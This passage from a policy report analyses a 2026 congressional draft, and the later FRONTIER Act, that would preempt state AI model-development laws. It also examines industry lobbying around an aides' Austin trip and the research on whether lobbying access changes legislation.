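The Hill's version still leaves open which laws count as "specifically regulating" development. Bullock noted that no existing preemption statute uses this phrase. He thinks it is narrower than "relating to" but broader than "expressly regulates". "Relating to" appears in some federal laws and covers almost anything connected with a subject. "Expressly regulates" comes from the federal law on spam email and covers only state laws that name the subject. In the pig case, the Supreme Court looked at what California's ban on selling certain meat did in practice and found that it worked as an order to slaughterhouses.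 Bullock expects courts to treat AI laws the same way. If a company could obey a state law only by changing how it trains its models, the draft would probably override that law, even if the state had written it as a rule about products.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, argues that he keeps leaving out the word "model". The draft defines a model as a set of weights. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, while a huge number of businesses build applications on models trained by others. State laws often call all of these businesses "developers". Under the draft, most of what they do comes after deployment, so states could keep regulating it.

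The reply is more convincing for existing state laws, because the draft expressly protects rules on products derived from a model. Its stated purpose is also to preempt regulation "specifically targeting" model development, which suggests that a law wouldn't be preempted just because it has a side effect on training. But Bullock's concern is reasonable for laws that companies can't obey without retraining a model, and nobody can be sure how a court would interpret a new phrase. He suggested amending the draft to make clear that it overrides only frontier safety laws. If the sponsors intend no more than that, they would give up little by accepting the amendment and would probably win over some opponents.

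### How four state laws would fare

The draft would preempt **California's SB 53**, which has required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. Trahan's office describes SB 53 as one of the laws that the draft would "federalize", but Roll Call noted that the draft makes no distinction between federalising a law and preempting it. California could no longer enforce SB 53, though its attorney general could help enforce the federal version. The federal version is similar but lacks, for example, California's requirement that companies give employees an anonymous way to raise safety concerns.

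The draft would also override New York's RAISE Act, another frontier safety law, for the same reason. New Yorkers would lose a little more than Californians. Their law allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while the draft usually gives them 15 days. New York also requires large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them, and the draft does not.

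In April 2026, before the draft came out, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department joined the case, and a court halted enforcement that month. Colorado then replaced the act with a milder law, SB 26-189, on automated systems that help make important decisions about people. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override the new law. That seems too pessimistic, because most companies the Colorado law covers build or use decision-making software and don't train the underlying models. Colorado might lose its power over the few that train models, but the rest of the law would probably survive.

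Whether the draft would block a state deepfake law depends on whom the law punishes. A state law against sharing fake sexual images of someone without their consent applies to people who use AI, so it would remain in force. Texas also prohibits developing an AI system intended to produce illegal deepfakes, and Bullock listed that provision among those the draft would override. But the Texas attorney general can't seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, which makes the provision look more like a rule about products on the market. It would probably still apply to most companies. A company that trained its own model to produce illegal deepfakes might be able to argue that the draft blocks the provision, but it would still face general laws on abuse material.

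The same reasoning gives tentative answers for several other laws:

| State law | Subject | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier safety frameworks and incident reports | Overridden |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier safety frameworks and incident reports | Overridden |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier safety, with outside audits | Overridden |
| California AB 2013 | Summaries of training data | Overridden |
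| California SB 942 | Watermarks on AI-generated media | Partly overridden |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions about people | Mostly survives |
| Texas deepfake provision | Systems built to make illegal deepfakes | Probably survives |
| Idaho chatbot law | Safety duties for companies that offer chatbots | Survives |

Trahan's own office says the draft would override the laws in the first five rows, at least in part. Whether it would override the other three depends on how courts would read the clause. Idaho's law is the easiest of the three to judge, because companies can comply by adding warnings, filters and parental controls to a chatbot, and the law expressly avoids making model developers liable for what other companies' chatbots do.

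### Arguments for one standard and for state authority

Obernolte and Trahan argued in their opinion piece that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines", since companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. They also argued that people's protection should not depend on their zip code. This reasoning works well for catastrophic risks. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a California safety law also protects people in Ohio, and it makes little sense for several states to write slightly different versions of it. The argument is weaker for AI in areas like hiring, where the harm is local and states already have different employment laws.

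A better argument for a national standard is that the federal government is more capable of running one. Bullock used auditing as an example. Under the Illinois law, companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so auditors would compete to be the least troublesome. CAISI could set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licences of auditors who went easy on their clients. Bullock also noted that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a very general document, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. This all assumes the Commerce Department would want to do the job properly, and he was not sure it would.

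His case grew stronger on 12 June, when the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Whether or not the decision was wise, officials made it in a hurry, with powers Congress had designed for other purposes. A federal law on frontier models would have given them a procedure to follow.

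Some supporters of state authority argue that development and use can't be cleanly separated in practice. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that a business that rents a model can't see the training data or change the weights. If the model discriminates against disabled job applicants, the evidence may exist only in the developer's records. States that could regulate only the business would have no authority over the developer, the only company that can fix the problem at its source.

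That is a good objection to how the draft divides responsibility, but the group goes too far in suggesting that nearly all state laws on children's safety, workers and artists' rights are about development. A company can often prevent a harm without retraining a model, such as by filtering its output or having a person check its decisions. Many of those laws are also general laws, which the draft exempts.

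Branch, of Public Citizen, is right that states would lose authority, and the ordinary meaning of "federalize" shouldn't obscure that. But he was talking about harms that consumers already suffer. Most of those, such as scams, fake images and unfair loan decisions, come from the use of AI, which states could still regulate. His criticism would have been more accurate if he had aimed it at future harms from the models themselves.

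Bullock's main objection was that the draft would block future state laws. As models improve, he expects states to pass safety laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. This is probably the strongest argument against the override, because AI can change a lot in three years and Congress might be as slow to update its rules as it was to write them. Trahan's office replies that the expiry date would force Congress to stay engaged. It might, but if Congress did nothing, the federal safety rules would expire along with the override.

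Some opponents would accept preemption if the federal law offered more protection in return. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He thought the draft failed that test on child safety, where many states have passed laws and the draft offers very little. How badly it fails depends on whether it would override state chatbot laws. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) described state lawmakers as "on edge" about losing their powers.

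By mid-June the draft had drawn opposition from industry groups as well as from labour and civil society, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Anthropic had argued that preemption should be "construed narrowly", with doubts resolved in the states' favour, according to an article for the Washington Legal Foundation by Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom.

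### Earlier attempts

On 22 May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, as McDermott Will & Emery's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation* reported. This moratorium would have covered all eight laws in the table above, at least in part, and came with no federal safety rules to replace them. Supporters in the Senate tried to save it by cutting it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

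President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told several agencies to find ways to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't override state law by itself, so its effect depended on what those agencies did. The Justice Department set up a task force in January to sue states and soon had a success in the Colorado case. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify states with "onerous" laws by 11 March so that it could make them ineligible for some federal broadband money. Jung found that it still hadn't done so in late June. The Federal Trade Commission had also missed its deadline for a statement on how consumer protection law might preempt state rules.

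Lawsuits deal with one law at a time, and the government has to show that each one is unlawful. That is probably why the White House turned back to Congress in March 2026 with a framework asking it to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released her own draft the same month. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it would override conflicting state laws, but also impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and require annual audits of high-risk systems for political bias.

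Compared with these attempts, the Obernolte and Trahan draft was a compromise. It would block fewer state laws than the moratorium, for less time, and set federal rules in return.

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and the four colleagues who had joined them never introduced the full draft. On 23 July they instead introduced a shorter bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte (2026) said in its announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, that the bill came out of the broader framework. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that it keeps the audits and transparency reports for frontier developers as a stand-alone measure.

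The new bill probably still overrides some state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that the sponsors promised uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which in June called the draft's override a generational mistake, responded more warmly to the new bill under the headline *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). This suggests that the sponsors had narrowed the override, strengthened the safety rules, or both.

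The Speaker referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. The three Energy and Commerce lawyers who had gone to Austin were then in a position to handle it, but they had little chance to do so. In September, LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), still listed the referral as the latest action, and a search found no hearing or committee vote.

*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that the time to act before the midterms had essentially run out, though a few senators were still trying. According to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. One bipartisan rival was the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, from Senators Todd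 Young and Maria Cantwell, which the June draft had incorporated. It would have CAISI help agencies develop voluntary practices. Jung suggested that it could eventually lead to field preemption, but that seems unlikely, because voluntary guidelines leave states plenty of room to make binding rules.

The larger obstacle was that party leaders disagreed about whether to regulate at all. After several industry leaders warned publicly about the dangers of AI, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down". Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted Congress to act immediately. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported both positions the week most members were leaving Washington to campaign.

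Democrats did well in the November midterms, which makes federal AI rules more likely and a broad override of state laws less likely. Foushee, who helps lead the House Democrats' AI commission, had denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states, and the commission had said the June draft could not even serve as a basis for discussion. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute post, expected the new members to want strict regulation but noted that any bill would have to survive a possible Trump veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the results could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

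The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely. A member would then have to reintroduce it. The basic bargain may well return, since Democrats want safety rules, the White House wants fewer state laws, and each needs the other to get what it wants. Until they agree, every state law the draft would have overridden stays in place unless a court or the state removes it.

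## What the hosts and their trade association asked for

For months before the Austin trip, ITI had publicly asked for a federal AI law that would override state rules. The host companies' positions are harder to establish. Google asked for preemption in its own name, and Nvidia and Dell belong to an association that did. There is little or no evidence of the other five main hosts' positions.

### ITI's position

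In October 2025, ITI responded to a White House request for comments on AI regulation. It warned that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and it asked for a single "risk-based" federal standard that would preempt state regulations (Smith, 2025, *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation*). A risk-based standard puts stricter duties on AI that could do more harm. By Shaw's count, only a little over 100 AI bills became law that year.

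On 10 December, the day before President Trump signed his order against state AI laws, Oxman urged him and Congress to set a "clear, preemptive national framework" rather than leave businesses to navigate "fifty different regulatory regimes", according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025). Six months later, Oxman welcomed the draft and again called for "preemptive federal AI legislation", in a statement Shaw quoted. He supported that goal in the quoted remarks but said little about the rest of the draft, though he may have said more in his full statement.

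The fullest account of what ITI wanted from Congress dates from 11 June, the day after the Sludge article. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, spoke for ITI before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. His main requests were for Congress to:

- write CAISI into law and give it more money
- renew the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, which was due to lapse on 30 September
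- extend a tax credit for chip factories beyond the end of 2026
- speed up permits for power lines and other grid projects
- give more money to the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, and leave the technical details of those controls to it.

Flynn did not mention preemption, audits or developers' liability for harm. The committee handles export controls, so this omission doesn't show that ITI had lost interest in preemption. But many of ITI's other requests fit the Austin trip better than preemption does. Flynn listed five export control bills that had advanced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee, whose deputy staff director was one of the ten travellers. He also wanted the government to press US allies to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment, which would help an American equipment maker such as Applied Materials compete with foreign rivals.

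The testimony and the trip also shared a theme. Flynn organised his argument around the "American AI stack", and the institute had called its programme "Building the American Tech Stack." He argued that a rule aimed at one layer affects the others. A regulation on AI models, for example, changes how cloud companies allocate computing power and therefore how many chips they buy. That would explain why a chipmaker might care about state laws on models it doesn't build. Aides who had just toured most of the layers would probably find the argument easy to follow, although the agenda doesn't show that anyone made it in Austin.

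Shaw also wrote that ITI and its members had lobbied to limit AI developers' liability and to make safety standards voluntary. ITI's own statements support this only indirectly. Flynn requested liability protection only for companies that share information about cyber threats, which is much narrower than protection for a developer whose model hurts someone.

ITI seems to prefer voluntary standards. Mitchell (2025), in *ITI proposes national AI strategy to define steps for adopting, integration*, reported that ITI had pointed policymakers to existing frameworks and to industry's leadership on standards. Flynn praised Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up what Roll Call described as voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In its October submission, ITI had even asked agencies to revisit the voluntary commitments that AI companies made under President Biden. But a federal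 standard strong enough to replace state laws would probably have to bind companies in some way, and none of these statements rules out binding rules.

### How to read a lobbying report

Organisations that lobby the federal government must file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. ITI's report for the second quarter of 2026 covers AI only in general terms, and its members' reports are often no clearer, including Dell's *Lobbying Report* for April to June, signed on 19 July. Dell's name is missing from some copies, but the report's identification number matches the one in Dell Technologies' registration record.

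A reader can work through such a report in this order:

1. **Check the quarter.** Dell's report covers both the Austin trip and the release of the draft. A report for January to March covers neither.
2. **Find the total.** A company gives one figure for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and does not divide it by subject.
3. **Look under every subject heading.** Dell mentioned AI under technology, defence and trade. The defence entry concerns the Pentagon's own computing programmes, which have nothing to do with state AI laws.
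4. **Read the specific issues.** Dell named the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track exported AI chips, and the GAIN AI Act, another proposal about chip exports. It did not mention preemption or the draft.
5. **See whom the company lobbied.** On grid modernisation, Dell reported contacting only the Department of Energy, so its work on that subject did not involve Congress.
6. **Look at the lobbyists' names and former jobs.** Nvidia (2026) listed five lobbyists in its first-quarter report, three of whom used to work for House members. The policy director who spoke at the first dinner in Austin was not among the five.

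The form has no space to show whether a company supports or opposes what it lobbied on. Dell and Nvidia both listed the Chip Security Act. ITI publicly criticises the act, and both companies probably oppose it too, but a supporter would have made the same entry. Likewise, ITI and Public Citizen could both report lobbying on "preemption of state AI laws" while asking for opposite things. Finding out a company's position requires a public statement, testimony or a comment to an agency.

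Dell's omission of the draft also proves little, because the draft had no bill number in June and Dell's general entry on AI could cover it.

Summaries of these reports can add errors. Legis1's *Dell Technologies Lobbying Hits $1.62M in First Quarter, Disclosure Leaves Issues Blank* criticised Dell for not listing any specific issues. But Quiver Quantitative, which also tracks lobbying data, quoted a long list of issues from a Dell report for the same quarter and amount. Legis1 had probably used an incomplete copy.

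### Where the main hosts stood

A company that lobbied for preemption itself has a clearer position than one that merely belongs to an association that did. The eight main corporate hosts compare as follows:

| Host | Position on preemption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Asked for it in its own name | Submission to the White House in 2025 |
| Nvidia | Supported through associations | Member of ITI and TechNet |
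| Dell | Supported through an association | Member of ITI |
| Amazon | Not established | A campaign group's allegation |
| Samsung | Not established | None |
| AMD | Not established | None |
| Cisco | Not established | None |
| Applied Materials | Not established | None |

While the White House was preparing an AI action plan in 2025, Google asked the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development," TechTarget reported. Google made the request in a public comment to the executive branch, so it doesn't prove that the company lobbied Congress on the subject. Still, Google had taken this position more than a year before its policy staff briefed the aides.

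Google's position was also narrower than ITI's. ITI wanted one federal standard to replace state AI regulations generally, while Google referred to the development of frontier models. The draft would override state regulations only on model development, which is much closer to Google's request.

Nvidia lists both ITI and TechNet, a network of technology executives, among its associations. TechNet welcomed the draft as a step towards national rules that avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation." Nvidia's own lobbying appears to have been mostly about issues other than preemption. In its first-quarter report, it named three bills on AI and trade, including the Chip Security Act. Under energy, labour, computing and defence, it mentioned AI but said no specific legislation was involved. The report predates the draft, so Nvidia could have taken up preemption later.

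Legis1 identified Dell as an ITI member, and Dell's second-quarter report gives no sign that it had a separate position on preemption.

Tech Oversight's *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* alleges that Google, Amazon and several other companies are pushing for "blanket AI preemption, which would ban state AI laws." Tech Oversight campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Its description doesn't match Google's 2025 request, which covered only frontier development. The allegation about Amazon may be correct, but it needs support from a company statement or filing.

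The lobbying reports and policy statements of Samsung, AMD, Cisco and Applied Materials have not yet been checked, so the gaps in the table don't mean these companies were neutral. Some or all of them may belong to ITI, which represents chipmakers and other hardware companies.

Even membership in ITI is fairly weak evidence of what a company wants. Anthropic is apparently a member, since Flynn credited ITI's members with new cybersecurity programmes and cited one of Anthropic's, but Anthropic had argued for reading preemption narrowly. An association can also adopt a position because a few members care about it a lot and the others don't object. That may have happened with preemption, since most of ITI's hardware companies have little to do with the state laws the draft would override.

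The University of Texas and the two baseball clubs don't belong in this comparison, because there is no reason to think any of them took a position on state AI laws.

Shaw's summary described Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and others as "lobbying Congress to preempt state AI regulations." This fits ITI reasonably well, and probably Google. It is accurate for Nvidia and Dell only through their trade associations, and the free part of the article contains no evidence that it applies to Samsung.

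### What the draft granted and refused

Set beside the draft, the known requests had mixed results:

| Asked for | By whom | Result in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state AI regulations | ITI | Partly granted, for three years and only for laws on developing models |
| Preemption of state rules on frontier AI development | Google | Granted, for three years |
| One risk-based federal standard | ITI | Partly granted, with the strictest duties for the largest frontier developers |
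| CAISI written into law, with more money | ITI | Granted |
| Renewal of the 2015 cyber law | ITI | Granted |
| Limits on developers' liability | ITI and its members, according to Shaw | Mostly refused, because people could still sue under state common law |
| Voluntary safety standards | ITI and its members, according to Shaw | Refused for large frontier developers, who would face mandatory audits |

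The requests that the draft most clearly met were on the least controversial subjects. BSA, a trade association for software companies, counted a stronger CAISI and the restored system for sharing cyber information among "areas of growing consensus". Flynn also made both requests a week after the draft came out, when it already included both provisions. The two rows therefore show that ITI and the sponsors agreed, but are poor evidence that ITI persuaded anyone.

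ITI got much less preemption than it had asked for. States could still regulate the use of AI, so a company selling hiring software in 50 states could still face 50 sets of rules, the problem Oxman had described in December. The company would benefit from the preemption only if it also trained its own models.

ITI welcomed the bill, and NetChoice, which represents online businesses, applauded its sponsors for negotiating "a strong, nationwide bipartisan law". But the Washington Examiner also found opponents among groups representing the industry.

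### Mandatory audits

The draft's compulsory audits for large frontier developers are the best test of Shaw's claim that ITI wanted voluntary standards. ITI would have had good reason to criticise the draft if its priority had been to keep safety rules voluntary, but Oxman praised it.

The simplest explanation is that ITI cared more about preemption than about the audits, which would cost most of its members nothing because few of them train frontier models. Of the Austin hosts, Google would most obviously need an auditor. Dell, which sells computers, and Applied Materials, which sells chipmaking machines, would be much less likely to need one.

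Some of the members that would have to pay for audits may not object to them either. OpenAI, which Flynn named as an ITI member, published its own proposal for a federal law. Third-party audits are among the proposal's most important requirements, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* also describes the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, the last of which requires outside audits, as building blocks for a federal one. OpenAI did not host the aides in Austin, but its proposal shows that ITI's members were not united against mandatory standards.

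The Institute for Security and Technology argued that the obligations OpenAI listed have to come in a particular order, and that OpenAI had not spelled out the prerequisites. An audit requirement means little until someone has decided what auditors should check and who is qualified to do it. The draft does give CAISI the job of licensing auditors.

Oxman may also have disliked the audits and decided not to say so. Welcoming a discussion draft commits an association to very little, and ITI could have praised the override in public while privately asking the sponsors to weaken the audits. If the industry wanted what Shaw said it wanted on this point, it had not got it by late July, when Obernolte and Trahan kept the audits in the FRONTIER Act.

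### The trip and the lobbying budgets

The Austin trip cost about $17,000, a tiny fraction of what the hosts spent on lobbying. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon spent $4.4 million on federal lobbying and Google $2.9 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Dell reported $1.62 million and Nvidia $1.29 million, bringing the total for these four hosts to about $10.2 million.

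Some of these totals are not strictly comparable. Nvidia used a tax-law definition of lobbying that also covers attempts to influence state legislation. Google's figure leaves out other parts of its parent company, Alphabet. Fortune (2026) put Alphabet's total for the quarter at $4.13 million, about $400,000 more than a year earlier.

Lobbying spending stayed high in the second quarter, when the trip took place and the draft was released. *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* reports that Amazon spent $4.36 million and Google $3.57 million, and that Google lobbied on trade, China, taxes and export controls. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* reports that six companies, including Alphabet and Nvidia, had 324 lobbyists working that quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

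These budgets pay for lobbying on every subject, from corporate tax to cloud computing, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they spent on preemption. But even if the time the hosts' staff gave the aides was worth ten times as much as the travel, the trip would have cost less than 2% of what the four companies spent on lobbying in the first quarter.

Public Citizen counted 3,570 people lobbying on AI in 2025, or 26% of all registered lobbyists, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). That was 168% more than in 2022, which implies about 1,330 that year. A heading in Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) gives a slightly lower share of 25%.

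The definition matters more, because Public Citizen counted anyone whose disclosures mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles and systems, or data centres; 90% of those it counted had mentioned AI specifically. That definition would include a Dell lobbyist who talked to Congress only about the Pentagon's AI programmes, and a consumer advocate who wanted stricter state laws. The total of 3,570 is a good measure of how many lobbyists the subject had attracted, but most of them may never have lobbied on preemption.

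## Whether paid access changes legislation

Experiments suggest that campaign donors get to meet more senior congressional officials than other constituents do, and that a lobbyist may have more success over a restaurant meal than in an office. A search found no study of whether a three-day trip for aides changes a bill. The Austin trip probably had little or no effect on the June draft. It may have had a modest effect on what the aides later told their bosses and which companies they called, but that would be very hard to prove.

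### Five ways a trip could matter

The simplest thing a trip can provide is access to an official's time. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes access as often necessary for influencing policy but not sufficient. Officials' time is limited, so access for one group leaves less for others, which can be unfair even if nobody changes their mind.

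Persuasion gives an aide a new belief, for example that differing state AI laws would ruin small companies. A lobbyist who wants to persuade should focus on undecided people, but in practice lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) models a legislator's office that cares about several issues but has too little time and staff for all of them, so more progress on one means less on the rest. In the model, a lobbyist who supplies research, draft amendments or a count of likely votes helps the office do more of what it already wanted to do, without changing how much it cares about an issue, as persuasion would.

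Suppose an aide works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them on AI. A lobbyist hands over a finished memo that saves four hours. The aide might spend one of those hours on AI and the other three on healthcare. Hall and Deardorff call this a simple grant. If the lobbyist instead offers an hour of help for every hour the aide spends on AI, an hour on AI achieves more relative to an hour on other work, and the aide might drop another task and spend 15 hours on AI. They call this a matching grant and think it is closer to how lobbying works. They expect lobbyists to help their strongest allies most, ignore opponents, and favour offices that can get a lot done, such as those of committee and party leaders.

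Gratitude for a gift can make someone feel obliged to the giver without any agreement between them. Bruce Freed, who runs the Center for Political Accountability, said in Politico's *Lobbyists exploit massive loophole to wine and dine lawmakers aides* (2024) that lobbyists and aides "become friends" when they meet socially. An outright trade of favours is a less likely explanation. Hall and Deardorff cite an estimate that farm groups won votes on a 1985 farm bill with about $180 more in contributions, and they doubt that anyone could buy a vote so cheaply.

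Regulatory capture is a slower process, in which the people who are supposed to regulate an industry come to see their job as the industry does. One route is the information that companies give Congress. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* argues that company briefings "fill the vacuum" left by Congress's lack of technical knowledge. Another route is the prospect of a lobbying job, which Shepherd and You (2019), in *Exit Strategy*, argue gives aides a reason to show off their legislative skills to future employers while they still work in Congress.

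Each explanation has different implications for the Austin trip:

| Explanation | What it predicts for Austin | Fit with what is known |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Hosts get long conversations with well-placed aides | Good |
| Persuasion | The institute seeks out undecided offices, and some change position | No known change of position |
| Legislative subsidy | The institute seeks out allies and powerful offices, which then work harder on shared goals | Good on powerful offices, doubtful on allies |
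| Gratitude | Aides favour the sponsor or hosts afterwards, whatever the arguments | Unknown |
| Capture | Aides gradually adopt the industry's view over many such contacts | Impossible to judge from one trip |

Committee and leadership aides made up 34 of the 77 people the ITI Institute invited and seven of the ten who went, which fits Hall and Deardorff's prediction about powerful offices. But the institute also invited two aides to Foushee, who firmly opposes preempting state laws. If preemption had been the trip's main purpose, Hall and Deardorff's model would predict no invitation for her office. The invitation makes more sense if the institute was looking for allies on chips or energy, or wanted a bipartisan group.

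### Donors and constituents

Kalla and Broockman ran the best experiment on money and access. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action emailed 191 House offices, all from one party, asking them to meet about a dozen of its local members to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. All the visitors had given money to political campaigns. The emails told 64 randomly chosen offices that the visitors were donors and the other 127 only that they were constituents, but were otherwise the same.

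| Most senior person who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Member, chief of staff, deputy chief or legislative director | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Being a donor had little effect on whether the group got a meeting, but a considerable effect on who attended. The second row compares eight of 64 offices with three of 127. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, though with so few meetings the true size of the effect is uncertain. The visitors were not rich or famous, and Kalla and Broockman wrote in a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network that well-known donors would presumably get access even more easily.

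The experiment provides almost no evidence on whether paid access changes legislation. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion in each group, and Congress never voted on it.

This result applies only partly to Austin. The ITI Institute is a charity and can't give money to campaigns, so the aides weren't rewarding a donor. The hosts clearly got access, since the Austin programme had at least 16 hours of sessions, compared with the 30 minutes CREDO requested from each office. The experiment suggests how unusual that access was. People who described themselves only as constituents never got a meeting with a chief of staff, and two of the ten Austin travellers were chiefs of staff.

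### Briefings, dinners and changed minds

In *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments in two state legislatures to test whether expert information from lobbyists changes legislators' positions, and found no effect in any of them.

The most relevant study took place in a southern state in 2016 and included 81 legislators and 16 bills to help veterans. A disabled veteran who lobbied as a volunteer briefed some legislators in person, and an aide to the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave others the same kind of briefing. Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of the bills on which nobody had briefed them, 13.5% of those assigned to the volunteer and 26.7% of those assigned to the aide.

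Camp and colleagues concluded that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than lobbyists. They may be right, and an earlier experiment with the same aide found a clear effect. But in their experiment, the aide was by chance assigned more of two especially popular bills. Adjusting for this reduced the aide's advantage from ten percentage points to four, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could be zero.

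In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges in a northern state emailed legislators about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly anyone did, whether or not they had received the lobbyists' research.

These results offer some reassurance to anyone who worries that a well-informed lobbyist can talk a legislator into anything, but they are less reassuring about the Austin trip. A one-page email is a much weaker form of contact than three days of tours. The bills were also largely finished when the lobbyists got in touch. Camp and colleagues think lobbying may matter more while legislators are still writing or amending a bill, which is the stage Congress was at when the aides went to Austin.

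*Social Lobbying*, a 2022 paper by Grose, Lopez and colleagues, reports an experiment in California that points the other way. They also describe it for general readers in Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*. A lobbying firm randomly divided all the state's legislators into three groups. It asked one group for meetings at the Capitol and another for meetings at a restaurant, and did not contact the third. In both settings, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support the same policy and post about it on social media.

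Legislators whom the lobbyist met socially were over 25 percentage points more likely to support the policy publicly than those in either of the other groups. For what appears to be the same experiment, Camp and colleagues report 12 points, which is still a large effect for one meal. The larger figure may cover only the legislators who accepted the invitation, and the smaller one everyone the firm tried to reach.

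This is the closest evidence on the two evening programmes in Austin, where the aides ate with people from Nvidia, Zoom, Cisco and ITI. But the California lobbyist made a specific request, and a social media post is easy for a legislator to provide. Nobody knows whether the Austin hosts asked for anything, and an aide who wanted to change the bill's override of state laws would have had to convince Obernolte and Trahan. The restaurant meetings were least effective with legislators whose views were far from the lobbyist's, which fits Hall and Deardorff's idea that lobbying mainly gets allies to do more.

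Most research on small gifts comes from medicine. In 2016, DeJong and colleagues compared American doctors' prescriptions with records of their meals from drug companies. Doctors who had accepted a single meal, usually worth less than $20, prescribed the promoted drug more often than doctors who had accepted none. The institute spent over ten times that amount on meals for a typical aide on the Austin trip. However, the companies may have invited doctors who already liked the drug, so the meal might not have caused the difference. A doctor can also act on slight goodwill many times a week without asking anyone, whereas an aide has to get a proposal past a member, a committee and usually the other party.

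Aides themselves report that conversations with interested groups affect their thinking. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed senior aides in August 2016, mostly chiefs of staff and legislative directors. They received 101 replies, a response rate of 9.6%. Few aides would openly admit that a donor had influenced them, so the survey used a list experiment, a method that hides each person's answer:

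1. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative or an aide from the other party. They reported how many of the four had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year, without saying which.
2. The other half saw the same list plus a fifth item, a group that had contributed to their member's campaign.
3. The first half gave an average of 2.84 and the second an average of 3.30. The difference suggests that about 45% of aides had gained a new perspective from a donor group.

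The 45% estimate is very rough, with a standard error of 27 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%. A "new perspective" also need not be the donor's, since a meeting might leave an aide more sceptical. The survey left out committee staff, who made up six of the ten Austin travellers. The survey is still useful evidence that senior aides are open to outside arguments, as their job more or less requires.

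### Studies of sponsored travel

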